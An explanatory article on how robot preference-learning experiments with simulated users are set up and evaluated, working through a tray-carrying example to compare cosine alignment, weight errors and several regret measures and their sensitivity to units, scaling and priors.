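# Comparing learned and true weight vectors in robot preference learning experiments

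## How a simulated preference experiment is set up

Preference learning is a way to find out how a person wants a robot to behave. The person watches two examples of robot behavior and picks the better one, and a program uses the choice to update its estimate of what the person wants. After a few dozen choices, the robot uses that estimate to plan its behavior. Researchers often assume that how much a person likes a behavior is a weighted sum of a few measurable quantities, such as speed or distance from obstacles, so the program only has to estimate the weights. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true weights in advance and can later compare them with the program's estimate. There are several ways to make this comparison, and their results don't always agree.

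People's choices between examples show what they want only indirectly, but more direct methods demand more of them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) noted in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to demonstrate some motions, such as moving a many-jointed robot arm or performing an aggressive driving maneuver, and find it just as hard to put a number on a motion they have watched. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) contrasted the request "rate the safety of this driving maneuver from 1 to 10" with the much easier question of whether one maneuver is safer than another. But each comparison gives little information, at most one bit according to Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh in *APReL*, their paper on a software library for such experiments.

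### Trajectories, features and the linear reward

A trajectory is one complete course of robot behavior, from start to finish: the states the robot passes through and the actions it takes on the way. Researchers do not try to model a person's reaction to every detail of it. They name a handful of features, quantities that a program can measure on any trajectory, and collect the measurements in a vector φ. A feature can be a sum or an average over the whole trajectory, or a single reading, such as how far from the basket a thrown object lands. The reward of a trajectory ξ is then

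R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ),

where the vector w holds one weight for each of the d features. A positive weight means that the person wants more of that feature, a negative weight that they want less.

For example, a robot might carry a tray through a room with people in it. Each trajectory has two features, time saved and clearance (the distance the robot keeps from people). Both are measured relative to an ordinary reference run, so a negative clearance means the robot passed closer to people than usual. Five trajectories are available, and the simulated person's true weights, w*, are (3, 4).

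| Trajectory | Time saved | Clearance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| U | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| V | −1 | −2 | −11 |
| F | 21 | −17 | −5 |

S is the best of the five. F is a fast route close to people. It gains 3 × 21 = 63 for time and loses 4 × 17 = 68 for clearance, which leaves −5. With these weights, this person will give up one unit of clearance only for at least 4/3 units of time.

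A fixed exchange rate is a strong assumption. A real person might trade clearance for time until the tray is about to hit someone's elbow, and then not at all. The choice of features is another weak point. Katz, Maleki and colleagues observed in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that researchers typically code the features by hand, and that a model with a poor set cannot represent what the user wants, however good the weights are. Most simulations leave this problem out because the experimenter builds the true reward from the same features that the learner uses, so some weight vector is always exactly right.

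### Why the user is a program

Real people don't know their own weights, and neither does anyone else. Someone who has just chosen S over T may be able to explain the choice, but cannot report that clearance counts for 4 and time for 3. An experiment with real people therefore has no true vector to compare with the learned one, so researchers must ask about something else. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of choosing questions. At the end, each participant saw two trajectories, one optimized for the weights from each method, and rated on a seven-point scale which fitted their preferences better. This is a sensible test of behavior, but it gives no direct information about the weights.

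A simulated user is a program that answers comparisons using true weights that the experimenter has stored and the learner cannot see. Running many simulated users is also easier than recruiting many people. Bıyık and Palan's group ran 100 simulated users on each of their test beds, but recruited 15 people for two of the simulated test beds and 12 for a physical robot.

### One run of the experiment

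At the start of a run, the experimenter's program draws the true weights at random. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weight vectors that describes what is plausible before it receives any answers. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) restricted the prior to vectors of length at most 1. Longer vectors are redundant because scaling a weight vector by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks trajectories.

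The learner then picks two trajectories, A and B, either at random or by a rule that looks for informative pairs. It sends them to the simulated user, which has to produce an answer. If it always chose the trajectory with the higher reward it would be more consistent than any human, so experimenters usually add error through the logistic choice model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (φ(A) − φ(B)))).

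The exponent contains the difference between the two rewards. The probability of choosing A is one half when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3, so the simulated user errs more often when the rewards are closer. This is logistic regression on feature differences, and Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* introduces the model that way. Bıyık and Palan's group wrote the same model as exp(R(A)) divided by exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)), a form that extends to questions with more than two options.

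With the tray robot, S's reward is 7 higher than T's, and the simulated user chooses S in 99.9% of cases. U's reward is only 1 higher than F's, so the user chooses F 27% of the time. Dividing the true weights by their length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). The trajectories stay in the same order, but the reward differences shrink to a fifth, so the user now chooses S over T in only 80% of cases and F over U in 45%. The direction of the weight vector alone determines which trajectories the user prefers. Under the logistic model, its length acts as a noise setting, and the shorter the vector, the closer the user is to guessing. Bıyık and colleagues mention a separate temperature parameter, β, that multiplies the reward and has the same effect.

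Not all experimenters use this model to simulate answers. For most of their test beds, including a driving simulator, Bıyık and Sadigh used a simulated user that never errs, and they used the noisy one only for an abstract linear system. It also matters whether the learner assumes the same kind of error that the simulated user makes. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) gave their learner a crude model in which the user errs at a constant rate, however similar the two options are, then tested it against a user whose errors depended on the similarity. Such a mismatch makes the test more realistic, since real people do not follow the formula either.

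After each answer the learner updates its distribution with Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w).

Weight vectors that made the answer likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next question. Suppose only two vectors are possible: (0.6, 0.8), and (0.8, −0.6), which describes someone who likes speed and also likes the robot to brush past people. Each starts at probability 0.5. The simulated user picks S over T. That answer has probability 0.80 under (0.6, 0.8) and 0.55 under (0.8, −0.6), so their posterior probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41. The learner has learned very little, because both kinds of user would probably have chosen S.

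S, T, U and V lie on one line in feature space, each one unit below the last on both features, so comparisons among them give information only about the sum of the two weights. F lies off that line. Under the weights (0.6, 0.8), S beats F by 3, while under (0.8, −0.6), F beats S by 26. A single comparison of S and F would therefore leave almost no doubt about which of these two weight vectors is the true one. This is why researchers put so much effort into choosing the pairs.

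Real learners consider infinitely many candidate vectors, and the posterior has no simple formula, so they approximate it with samples. The samples commonly come from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk through weight space that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 samples, and Bıyık and colleagues used 100. The learned weights, ŵ, are usually the posterior mean, estimated by averaging the samples.

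In the two-vector example, the mean is (0.68, 0.23), which has length 0.72 even though both candidates have length 1. Averaging vectors that point in different directions always gives a vector shorter than their average length, so a short mean suggests that the posterior is still spread out. The mean also matches neither candidate. It describes a person who cares strongly about speed and mildly about clearance, and no such person exists in this example. The gap between the mean and the plausible vectors can be wide early in a run, but it closes as answers accumulate and the samples cluster.

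The loop then repeats, with each new pair and answer updating the posterior and its mean. The experimenter records the learned weights as the answers come in, then repeats the procedure for other simulated users and averages the results, since a single run depends heavily on chance.

### The Driver test bed

Many papers in this literature use a small driving simulator called Driver. It shows a road from above, with one car that follows the learner's trajectories and another vehicle nearby. Wilde and colleagues describe a three-lane road and a human-driven second car. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues used, a trajectory consists of five pairs of steering and acceleration commands, each held for ten time steps, so ten numbers determine fifty steps of driving. Their appendix defines the four features, each averaged over the trajectory.

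| Feature | Average over the trajectory of | Likely sign of an ordinary driver's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane center | positive |
| Speed | (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed | negative |
| Heading | cos θ, where θ is the angle between the car and the road | positive |
| Other car | exp(−7x² − 3y²), where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances to the other car | negative |

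The lane feature equals 1 on a lane center and falls toward 0 as the car drifts away. It is 0.74 at a distance of 0.1 in the simulator's units and 0.07 at 0.3. The speed feature is smallest at a speed of 1, so a driver who wants to hold that speed has a negative weight on it. Because the raw features vary over different ranges, the same group rescaled each one to have unit variance under random driving. Without rescaling, a driver with a weight of 0.5 on both heading and speed could care about them to very different degrees.

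Wilde and colleagues also built an extended version with more features, including the distance travelled along the road, the lowest speed and the smallest distance to the other vehicle. The added features make the estimation problem harder and more realistic.

### Where the true weights come from

Experimenters have to decide what kinds of people the simulated users represent. Bıyık and colleagues drew their users' weight vectors uniformly from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1, so each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. In Driver this produces some odd preferences. Half of the simulated users have a negative weight on the lane feature, which means they prefer the car to be far from any lane. Half of all the users also like being close to the other car. Only one user in sixteen has all the signs in the table above.

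When Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 questions each, the learned driving preferences were very similar. Two people differed somewhat. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other counted some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. Even these two people's preferences were far from a typical uniform draw from the sphere.

Sampling users from the sphere favors no direction, so a learner cannot do well by assuming that everyone has sensible preferences. A method that works all over the sphere should also work in the small region where real people's preferences lie. However, a mean score over 100 users from the sphere mostly reflects preferences that real people do not hold, so a method could score better on average while doing worse for ordinary drivers.

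The other common choice is to sample the weights from a box. Wilde and colleagues give every weight a lower and an upper bound and sample uniformly between them. With bounds of 0 and 1 on each of n features, the box is [0,1]^n, and no simulated user can have a negative weight. The experimenter then has to define every feature so that the same sign makes sense for everybody, for instance by replacing closeness to the other car with distance from it. This excludes simulated users who prefer to drive off the road. It also builds knowledge about human preferences into the experiment. A learner whose prior covers the same box starts with that knowledge, while a learner with a prior over the whole ball has to use questions to acquire it. Learning curves from box and sphere experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

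Sampling weights uniformly from a box also favors directions toward the far corner, where all features matter equally, because the box's corners lie farther from the origin than its faces do. With two features, that direction is twice as likely as one along an axis, where only one feature matters. With four features, it is sixteen times as likely. Simulated users who care about only one feature are therefore rare, and whether such users are also rare in reality depends on the robot.

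### Two learners, one user

The tray robot's user fits either scheme. Scaled to (0.6, 0.8), the true weights lie on the unit sphere and inside the box, and both have the signs expected for someone who wants a quick delivery and no collisions.

Suppose that two learners have each finished questioning this simulated user. One returns the learned weights (1, 1), the near estimate, and the other returns (−1, 3), the far estimate. The names describe how close each vector lies to the true one when drawn as an arrow. The near estimate has both signs right but treats time and clearance as equally important, while the user values clearance a third more. The far estimate gives clearance much more weight than time saved. Its weight on time saved is negative, so it ranks the slower route higher when two routes have the same clearance, which this user would never do.

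The robot must choose among S, T, U, V and F using one of these two vectors instead of the true weights. Which learner learned better?

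## Computing the alignment between learned and true weights

By the most common measure, the learner that returned the near estimate did much better. That measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights:

m = (w* · ŵ) / (‖w*‖ ‖ŵ‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding weights, and ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Alignment is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

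For the near estimate, (1, 1), the numerator is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7. The lengths are 5 and √2, so m = 7 / 7.07 = 0.990. For the far estimate, (−1, 3), the numerator is −3 + 12 = 9 and the lengths are 5 and √10, so m = 9 / 15.8 = 0.569. Taking the arccosine gives the angular errors, 8.1° and 55.3°.

### Why researchers use the cosine

Bıyık and Sadigh called this formula the alignment metric and credited it to the 2017 paper by Sadigh and colleagues. They used it to compare ways of choosing questions and took a value close to 1 as a sign that the learner had converged.

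Cosine similarity suits this comparison partly because it ignores the length of both vectors, which doesn't affect how they rank trajectories. A learner whose prior only allows vectors of length at most 1 can never return true weights such as (3, 4), but it can still reach an alignment close to 1.

Alignment takes little compute because it doesn't need a planner. Scoring behavior requires finding the best trajectory under the learned weights, which can be a hard optimization problem. Bıyık and colleagues reported alignment for a simulated Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, but left Fetch out of their final comparison of optimized trajectories because its large action space made the optimization prohibitive. The compute needed also grows with the number of estimates. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) compared two kinds of question for 20 true weight vectors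 and for every number of questions from 0 to 40, which makes 1,640 learned distributions. Its driving reward had seven features, so each alignment took a handful of multiplications. The paper also reported regret, which required finding the best trajectory for each estimate in every test environment.

Finally, a simulated user has one weight vector for all tasks, so a single alignment value applies to every road layout or room with the same features, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose test tasks. But alignment doesn't show what the robot would do in any particular layout or room. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) starts from the observation that whole families of reward parameters can be indistinguishable in the behavior that matters.

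### Two formulas with the same name

The learner has a posterior over weights, and there is more than one way to compute a single alignment value from it. Bıyık and Sadigh averaged the sampled weight vectors, then took the cosine of that average with the true weights. Bıyık and colleagues took the cosine of each of 100 samples with the true weights, then averaged the cosines. Both groups credited their formula to the 2017 paper, so a citation of that paper does not identify which formula an experiment used.

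The cosine of the mean and the mean of the cosines can differ a lot. Suppose the posterior samples are unit vectors, half of them 30° to one side of the true direction and half 30° to the opposite side. Their errors cancel when averaged, so the mean vector points along the true weights and its cosine is 1. Each sample has a cosine of 0.87, so the mean of the cosines is 0.87.

When all samples have length 1, a simple identity connects the two:

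mean of the cosines = cosine of the mean × length of the mean.

In the 30° example, the mean vector has length 0.87. A spread-out posterior has a short mean vector, so the second formula penalizes uncertainty, unlike the first. If the samples have different lengths, as they do under Bıyık and Sadigh's prior, the identity no longer holds exactly because longer samples have more influence on the mean.

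The better formula depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If the robot plans with the posterior mean, the cosine of the mean measures the alignment of the vector it acts on. The mean of the cosines better reflects how far the learner has narrowed down the possibilities, and it is steadier at the start of a run. Before the learner receives any answers, samples from a prior that covers all directions average out to a very short vector pointing in a random direction, so the cosine of the mean could be almost anything, while the mean of 100 cosines stays close to 0.

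Basu and colleagues used two more variants. One is the dot product of the true weights with the most probable weight vector, which equals the cosine if both have length 1. The other is the total posterior probability of vectors whose dot product with the true weights is above 0.9. They described this second score as a more robust version of a simpler one, the posterior probability of the true weights.

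The table gives all four scores for the 30° example and for the small posterior from the previous section. That posterior puts probability 0.59 on the true direction, (0.6, 0.8), and 0.41 on a perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6).

| Score | Split at +30° and −30° | 0.59 on the truth, 0.41 at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the posterior mean | 1 | 0.82 |
| Mean of the cosines | 0.87 | 0.59 |
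| Cosine of the most probable vector | 0.87 | 1 |
| Probability on vectors with cosine above 0.9 | 0 | 0.59 |

The split posterior does better on the first two scores and worse on the last two. Its probability score is 0 because 0.87 is just below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the score would be 1.

Real experiments show a milder version of this. Basu and colleagues tested whether the learner improves faster if the user also names the feature most responsible for each choice. With simulated users who never erred, these richer questions did significantly better on every score, but the strength of the evidence varied. The F statistic, which compares the difference between two methods with the unexplained variation in the data, was 374 for the probability of the true weights, 34 for the probability above the threshold, and only 4.9 for the dot product (p = 0.02). A smaller experiment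 might have found a clear benefit on the first score and none on the last. One plausible reason for the difference in evidence is that the most probable vector can jump from one candidate to another after a single answer, while probabilities change more smoothly.

### Weight errors

Some plots show an error that falls toward zero instead of an alignment that rises toward 1. The simplest conversion is the rescaled weight error, (1 − m)/2, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the opposite direction. The near estimate has an error of 0.005 and the far estimate 0.215. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, this error is a quarter of the squared distance between their tips. It ranks estimates the same way alignment does, so the choice between them changes only how the plot looks.

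Mean squared error is different. It averages the squared differences between corresponding weights:

MSE = (1/d) Σ (ŵᵢ − w*ᵢ)².

Without rescaling, the near estimate is off by 2 and 3, so its mean squared error (MSE) is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. The far estimate is off by 4 and 1, so its MSE is 8.5. Halving the near estimate to (0.5, 0.5) doesn't change which trajectories it prefers, but it raises the MSE to 9.25, which is worse than the far estimate's. Scaling the learned and true vectors to length 1 first removes this problem, because the MSE then equals (2 − 2m)/d, which for a fixed d depends only on the alignment m.

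One good reason not to normalize the weight vectors is that, under the logistic model, a vector's length sets how noisy the user's answers are, so predicting those answers requires it. Alignment ignores length and treats (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) as a perfect match, while MSE counts the difference in length as error.

### What counts as a high value

An alignment near 1 can still correspond to a large angular error. The error is 25.8° at an alignment of 0.9, 18.2° at 0.95, and 8.1° at 0.99. For small angles, the gap between the alignment and 1 grows with the square of the angle, so a learner has to close three quarters of the gap to halve its angular error.

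The same change in alignment corresponds to a larger change in angle near 1 than near 0.5, which affects any rule that looks for changes in alignment. To tune when their learner stops asking questions, Bıyık and colleagues treated a simulated run as levelled off once three consecutive alignments fell within a band of width 0.02. Around 0.5, that band covers a change in angle of a little over 1°. From 0.98 to 1 it covers 11.5°, so a run could meet the criterion while the learner was still improving by several degrees with each question.

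Mean alignment over users can hide a poor result for one of them. If a learner recovers one user's weights exactly but is 60° off for another, its mean alignment is 0.75. A learner that is 41° off for both has about the same mean.

A natural baseline is a learner that guesses at random, returning a direction drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. Its average alignment is 0 because opposite guesses are equally likely and have opposite alignments. If the axes are rotated so that the true weights lie along the first one, the alignment is the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/d, and the standard deviation of the alignment is 1/√d.

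In Bıyık and Sadigh's test beds, the standard deviation ranges from 0.58 for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with three features, to 0.41 for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with six. The same alignment is therefore harder to reach by chance in Lunar Lander. The next table gives the percentage of random guesses that reach each alignment value in the two-feature tray example, in the four-feature Driver, and with the seven driving features of Basu and colleagues.

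| Alignment | Angular error | 2 features | 4 features | 7 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 14% | 1.9% | 0.12% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 10% | 0.7% | 0.015% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% | 0.06% | 0.0001% |

With two features, one random guess in seven reaches 0.9. With seven features, about one in 900 does.

All of this assumes that weights can be negative. The baseline is higher when the experimenter draws them from a box such as [0,1]^n, as Wilde and colleagues did, because two vectors with no negative entries can never be more than 90° apart. Their alignment can't fall below 0, and it is usually much higher. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) also restricted each weight to the range from 0 to some maximum, though its robot learned by watching a person do the task instead of asking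 for comparisons.

With a large number of features n, the average cosine is about 0.75. The product of two independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/4, and the square of one such number averages 1/3, so the numerator of the cosine is about n/4 and the denominator about n/3. With only two features the average is higher, at 0.84. The maximum of the box doesn't affect these averages, because changing it only rescales the vectors and the cosine doesn't depend on their length.

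Even 0.75, the average alignment from guessing at random, is too low a baseline for a learner with a box prior. Before the learner asks any questions, the mean of its prior is the center of the box, where all weights are equal. The alignment of this estimate with a random user averages 0.87 when there are many features and 0.92 when there are two, so the learning curve starts near 0.9 and has little room to rise.

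The near estimate, (1, 1), points in exactly this direction. With a box prior, a learner could return it without asking any questions and still score 0.990 with the tray robot's user, who happens to weigh the two features almost equally. With a sphere prior, a learner could reach it only by luck or by learning from the answers. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by plotting the alignment at zero questions along with the rest of the curve.

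### The effect of feature units

Suppose the experimenter now measures clearance in units ten times smaller, such as centimeters instead of decimeters. Every clearance value becomes ten times larger, so the weight on clearance has to become ten times smaller to describe the same person. The true weights change from (3, 4) to (3, 0.4). Trajectory S, with a time saving of 2 and a clearance that is now 10, still has a reward of 6 + 4 = 10. The same conversion changes the near estimate to (1, 0.1) and the far estimate to (−1, 0.3), and each trajectory's reward under either estimate also stays the same.

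The alignments do change:

| Unit of clearance | True weights | Near estimate | Far estimate | Alignment of near | Alignment of far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times coarser | (3, 40) | (1, 10) | (−1, 30) | 0.9997 | 0.994 |
| Original | (3, 4) | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) | 0.990 | 0.569 |
| Ten times finer | (3, 0.4) | (1, 0.1) | (−1, 0.3) | 0.999 | −0.911 |

In fine units, the far estimate points in nearly the opposite direction to the true weights. In coarse units, its alignment with them is 0.994, higher than the near estimate's alignment in the original units. The robot would behave identically with the far estimate in all three sets of units.

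This happens because the cosine sums products and squares of weights on different quantities. The time weight is measured in reward per unit of time and the clearance weight in reward per unit of distance, so their relative size depends on the units. When distance is in a small unit, the clearance weights are close to zero and all three vectors lie nearly along the time axis, where the far estimate has the wrong sign. When the unit is large, the vectors lie nearly along the clearance axis, where the far estimate has the correct sign.

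The near estimate has an alignment of at least 0.989 whatever units are used for these two features, because both of its signs are right and the ratio between its weights is off by only a third. An estimate with some signs right and some wrong, like the far estimate, can have almost any alignment from −1 to 1, depending on the units.

Even within one experiment, where all learners share the same units, the choice of units can change which of two learners scores higher. Suppose a third learner returns (3, −1), which would steer the tray toward people. In the original units its alignment is 0.316, worse than the far estimate's 0.569. In the fine units its estimate becomes (3, −0.1) and its alignment is 0.986, while the far estimate's is −0.911.

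The choice of units also affects the simulated users' preferences. Drawing true weights uniformly from the sphere gives time and clearance equal importance per unit, on average. The typical simulated user therefore cares ten times as much about a given distance when clearance is measured in centimeters as when it is measured in decimeters. Changing the units and then drawing new users changes both the alignment measure and the population of users.

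If the experimenter rescales every feature to unit variance, as Bıyık and colleagues did, the alignment no longer depends on whether distance was recorded in centimeters or decimeters, but it does depend on which trajectories are used to compute the variance. In the tray example, standardizing over all five trajectories gives the far estimate an alignment of 0.418. Without F, the fast route close to people, the two features have equal spread and the alignment returns to 0.569. The near estimate gets 0.990 in both cases. Including one unusual trajectory therefore changes the far estimate's score by 0.15, even though the learned preferences are the same.

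Standardizing matters more when the features are learned, because nobody chose their units. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) still models the reward as a weighted sum of features, but allows those features to be learned from data, for example with a neural network. The scale of a learned feature has no physical meaning and may change when the network is retrained, so an alignment computed on the raw features depends partly on the training run. Weighting the cosine by the feature covariance removes the dependence on units, and the resulting measure is closely related to agreement in how trajectories are ranked.

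## Computing the regret of the learned behavior

Judged by what the robot does, the two learners swap places. With the far estimate the robot takes S, the route this user likes best. With the near estimate it takes F, the fast route close to people. Regret puts a number on the difference. It is the true reward lost by doing what is best under the learned weights instead of what is best under the true ones. For a single task, the experimenter computes it in four steps:

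1. Find ξ̂, the trajectory with the highest reward under the learned weights.
2. Find ξ*, the trajectory with the highest reward under the true weights.
3. Score both trajectories with the true weights.
4. Subtract the score of ξ̂ from the score of ξ*.

As a formula:

regret = w* · φ(ξ*) − w* · φ(ξ̂).

| Trajectory | True reward | Reward under the near estimate | Reward under the far estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
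| S | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| T | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| U | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| V | −11 | −3 | −5 |
| F | −5 | 4 | −72 |

The near estimate scores F at 4 and S at 3 because it treats the two features as equally important. F's true reward is −5 and S's is 10, so the regret is 10 − (−5) = 15. The far estimate ranks S first, so its regret is 0. Regret uses the learned weights only to choose the trajectory and the true weights to evaluate it. Subtracting the near estimate's score for F from S's true reward would give 10 − 4 = 6, which is meaningless because the two scores come from different weights.

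Since the reward is a weighted sum, regret is the sum of one term per feature. For the near estimate it is 3 × (2 − 21) + 4 × (1 + 17) = −57 + 72 = 15. The robot gains 57 in reward from time and loses 72 from clearance by taking F instead of S. Unlike alignment, regret doesn't depend on the units of the features, because changing units doesn't change any trajectory's reward.

### Regret for policies

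In many problems the robot can't fix the whole trajectory in advance, because people move and wheels slip. It follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, and the same policy can produce a different trajectory each time. The experimenter then replaces the reward of a trajectory with the expected return J(π), the average true reward that policy π collects:

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂),

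where π* is the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one. With a weighted-sum reward, J(π) is the dot product of the true weights and the policy's average features.

Suppose that when the tray robot aims for S, someone steps in front of it one time in ten and it ends up on V. Aiming for S then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7.9, which is still the best available. The near estimate always gets F, so its regret is 7.9 − (−5) = 12.9. The calculation uses the best policy's expected return of 7.9, rather than the 10 the robot gets when nobody steps in front of it. If the experimenter estimates the two returns by running each policy many times, the regret also contains sampling error.

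*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, uses a broader definition of regret. It is the most true reward that a robot could lose by switching from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks higher. This covers a robot that improves its behavior under the learned reward without reaching the optimum. Among the five tray trajectories, the worst such switch under the near estimate is from S to F, which loses 15 in true reward. The far estimate has an ordinary regret of 0, but it ranks V above F, and switching from F to V loses 6. A robot that can only choose between F and V would make that switch, although one that could plan perfectly never would.

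### Absolute regret, ratios and ranges

A regret of 15 is hard to interpret by itself, because dividing the true weights by 5 cuts it to 3 without changing the user's preferences. Drawing all users' weights from the unit sphere removes this variation in scale, but rewards still vary more in some tasks than in others, and those tasks dominate the average regret across tasks.

Under the logistic choice model, the regret can be read as the log-odds that the user would choose the best trajectory over the learned one. At a regret of 15, the user would almost always choose the best trajectory. This holds only if the experimenter computes regret with the same weight vector that generates the user's answers, without rescaling it.

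Dividing by the best available reward gets rid of the length:

relative reward = (w* · φ(ξ̂)) / (w* · φ(ξ*)).

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, reported relative reward alongside alignment. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, preferred relative reward to absolute regret for comparisons with alignment because its values lie between 0 and 1 and the best value is 1. That holds when all rewards are positive. The near estimate has a relative reward of −5/10 = −0.5, which is outside this range, and a relative regret of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, or 150% of the available reward.

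Relative reward is a ratio, so it depends on where zero lies, which is often arbitrary. The tray robot's features are differences from a reference run. If the experimenter picks a reference run that is 30 units slower, every trajectory saves 30 more units of time and gains 90 in reward. S now scores 100 and F scores 85, so the relative reward of the near estimate rises from −0.5 to 0.85, even though the robot takes the same route. With a reference run 3 units faster than the original, S scores 1 and F scores −14, and the relative reward is −14. A single user with a value like this can outweigh dozens of others in an average. Subtracting the mean from each feature, a routine step in machine learning, also moves zero.

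When all rewards are negative, a worse path gets a ratio above 1, which wrongly suggests that it is better than the best path. Wilde and Alonso-Mora gave the example of a robot that drives along curved paths and loses reward for length and jerkiness. The best path scores −5.84 and the path for one learned estimate scores −6.36, so the ratio is 1.09. They invert the ratio in such cases, which gives 0.92, and they note that rewards of mixed sign need normalizing first.

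Path error is the corresponding measure for costs, which the robot tries to keep low:

path error = (true cost of the learned path) / (lowest true cost) − 1.

In the curved-path example, with the rewards turned into costs, the path error is 6.36/5.84 − 1 = 0.09, so the learned path costs 9% more than the optimal one. This measure is easy to understand for quantities that are always positive, such as length or travel time, but it has no upper limit and fails when costs can be negative. Treating the tray robot's costs as negative rewards gives the near estimate a path error of 5/(−10) − 1 = −1.5, which is better than a perfect learner's 0.

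Experimenters have used different formulas for regret. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues defined it as the ratio of the two costs, so that a perfect learner scored 1, but used 1 minus the ratio for experiments with rewards. The 2021 scale-feedback paper defined it as a difference.

Dividing the absolute regret by the range of true rewards, from the best trajectory to the worst, solves both the length problem and the zero problem:

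normalized regret = (w* · φ(ξ*) − w* · φ(ξ̂)) / (highest true reward − lowest true reward).

The tray robot's rewards run from −11 to 10, so the near estimate loses 15 of a possible 21, or 0.71. The next table gives its scores under three descriptions of the same user and the same five routes.

| Measure | Original | Reference run 30 units slower | True weights divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute regret | 15 | 15 | 3 |
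| Relative reward | −0.5 | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| Path error (cost = −reward) | −1.5 | −0.15 | −1.5 |
| Regret divided by range | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The range also helps describe how strongly a user prefers one trajectory to another. In the 2021 paper, users showed this by placing a slider between the two trajectories. In the paper's model of an error-free user, the slider position depends on the reward difference divided by the largest difference available. If the slider reaches an end only at that largest difference, the tray user comparing S with F would move it 0.71 of the way toward S.

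A weakness of the range is that it depends on the worst trajectory. Suppose the robot could also drive straight through a crowd, with a true reward of −990. The range becomes 1,000 and the near estimate's normalized regret falls to 0.015, although the robot still takes F. An experimenter can guard against this by taking the range only over trajectories that some plausible user would want, but then has to decide which users are plausible. Finding the worst trajectory also requires solving another planning problem.

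If all policies earn the same reward, the range is zero and division by it is undefined. Skalse and colleagues avoided this in their definitions by multiplying the other side of the inequality by the range. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an environment of this kind, which moves to a random state whatever the robot does. Regret is always zero there, even for a learner that has every preference reversed.

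Less extreme tasks can also be too easy, so a random-guess baseline is as useful for regret as it is for alignment. If a learner guesses a direction uniformly at random, the tray robot takes S 25% of the time, F 47% and V 28%, for an average regret of 13.0. The near estimate has a regret of 15, which is worse than that average.

### Averaging over the posterior

A learner that returns a posterior gives the experimenter a choice, as it did for alignment. One option is to plan once with the posterior mean and compute the regret of that trajectory. The other is to plan separately for each sampled weight vector and average the regrets:

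expected regret = average over w in the posterior of [w* · φ(ξ*) − w* · φ(ξ_w)],

where ξ_w is the best trajectory under the sample w. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, used this form to measure how quickly a robot learns from its questions.

Either the regret of the mean or the expected regret can be larger. If a posterior gives equal probability to the near and far estimates, both scaled to length 1, their mean is (0.20, 0.83). This mean picks S, so its regret is 0, while the expected regret is half of 15, or 7.5. The posterior from the first section puts probability 0.59 on the true direction and 0.41 on the perpendicular one, (0.8, −0.6). Its mean picks F and has a regret of 15, while the expected regret is 0.41 × 15, about 6.

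As with alignment, the regret of the mean weight vector suits a robot that acts on the mean. Expected regret is the average loss of a robot that draws one weight vector from its posterior and acts on it. Computing it takes one planning run per sample, which is slow when planning is hard. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, could compute it with 2,000 samples because their robot had the simple task of placing a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate.

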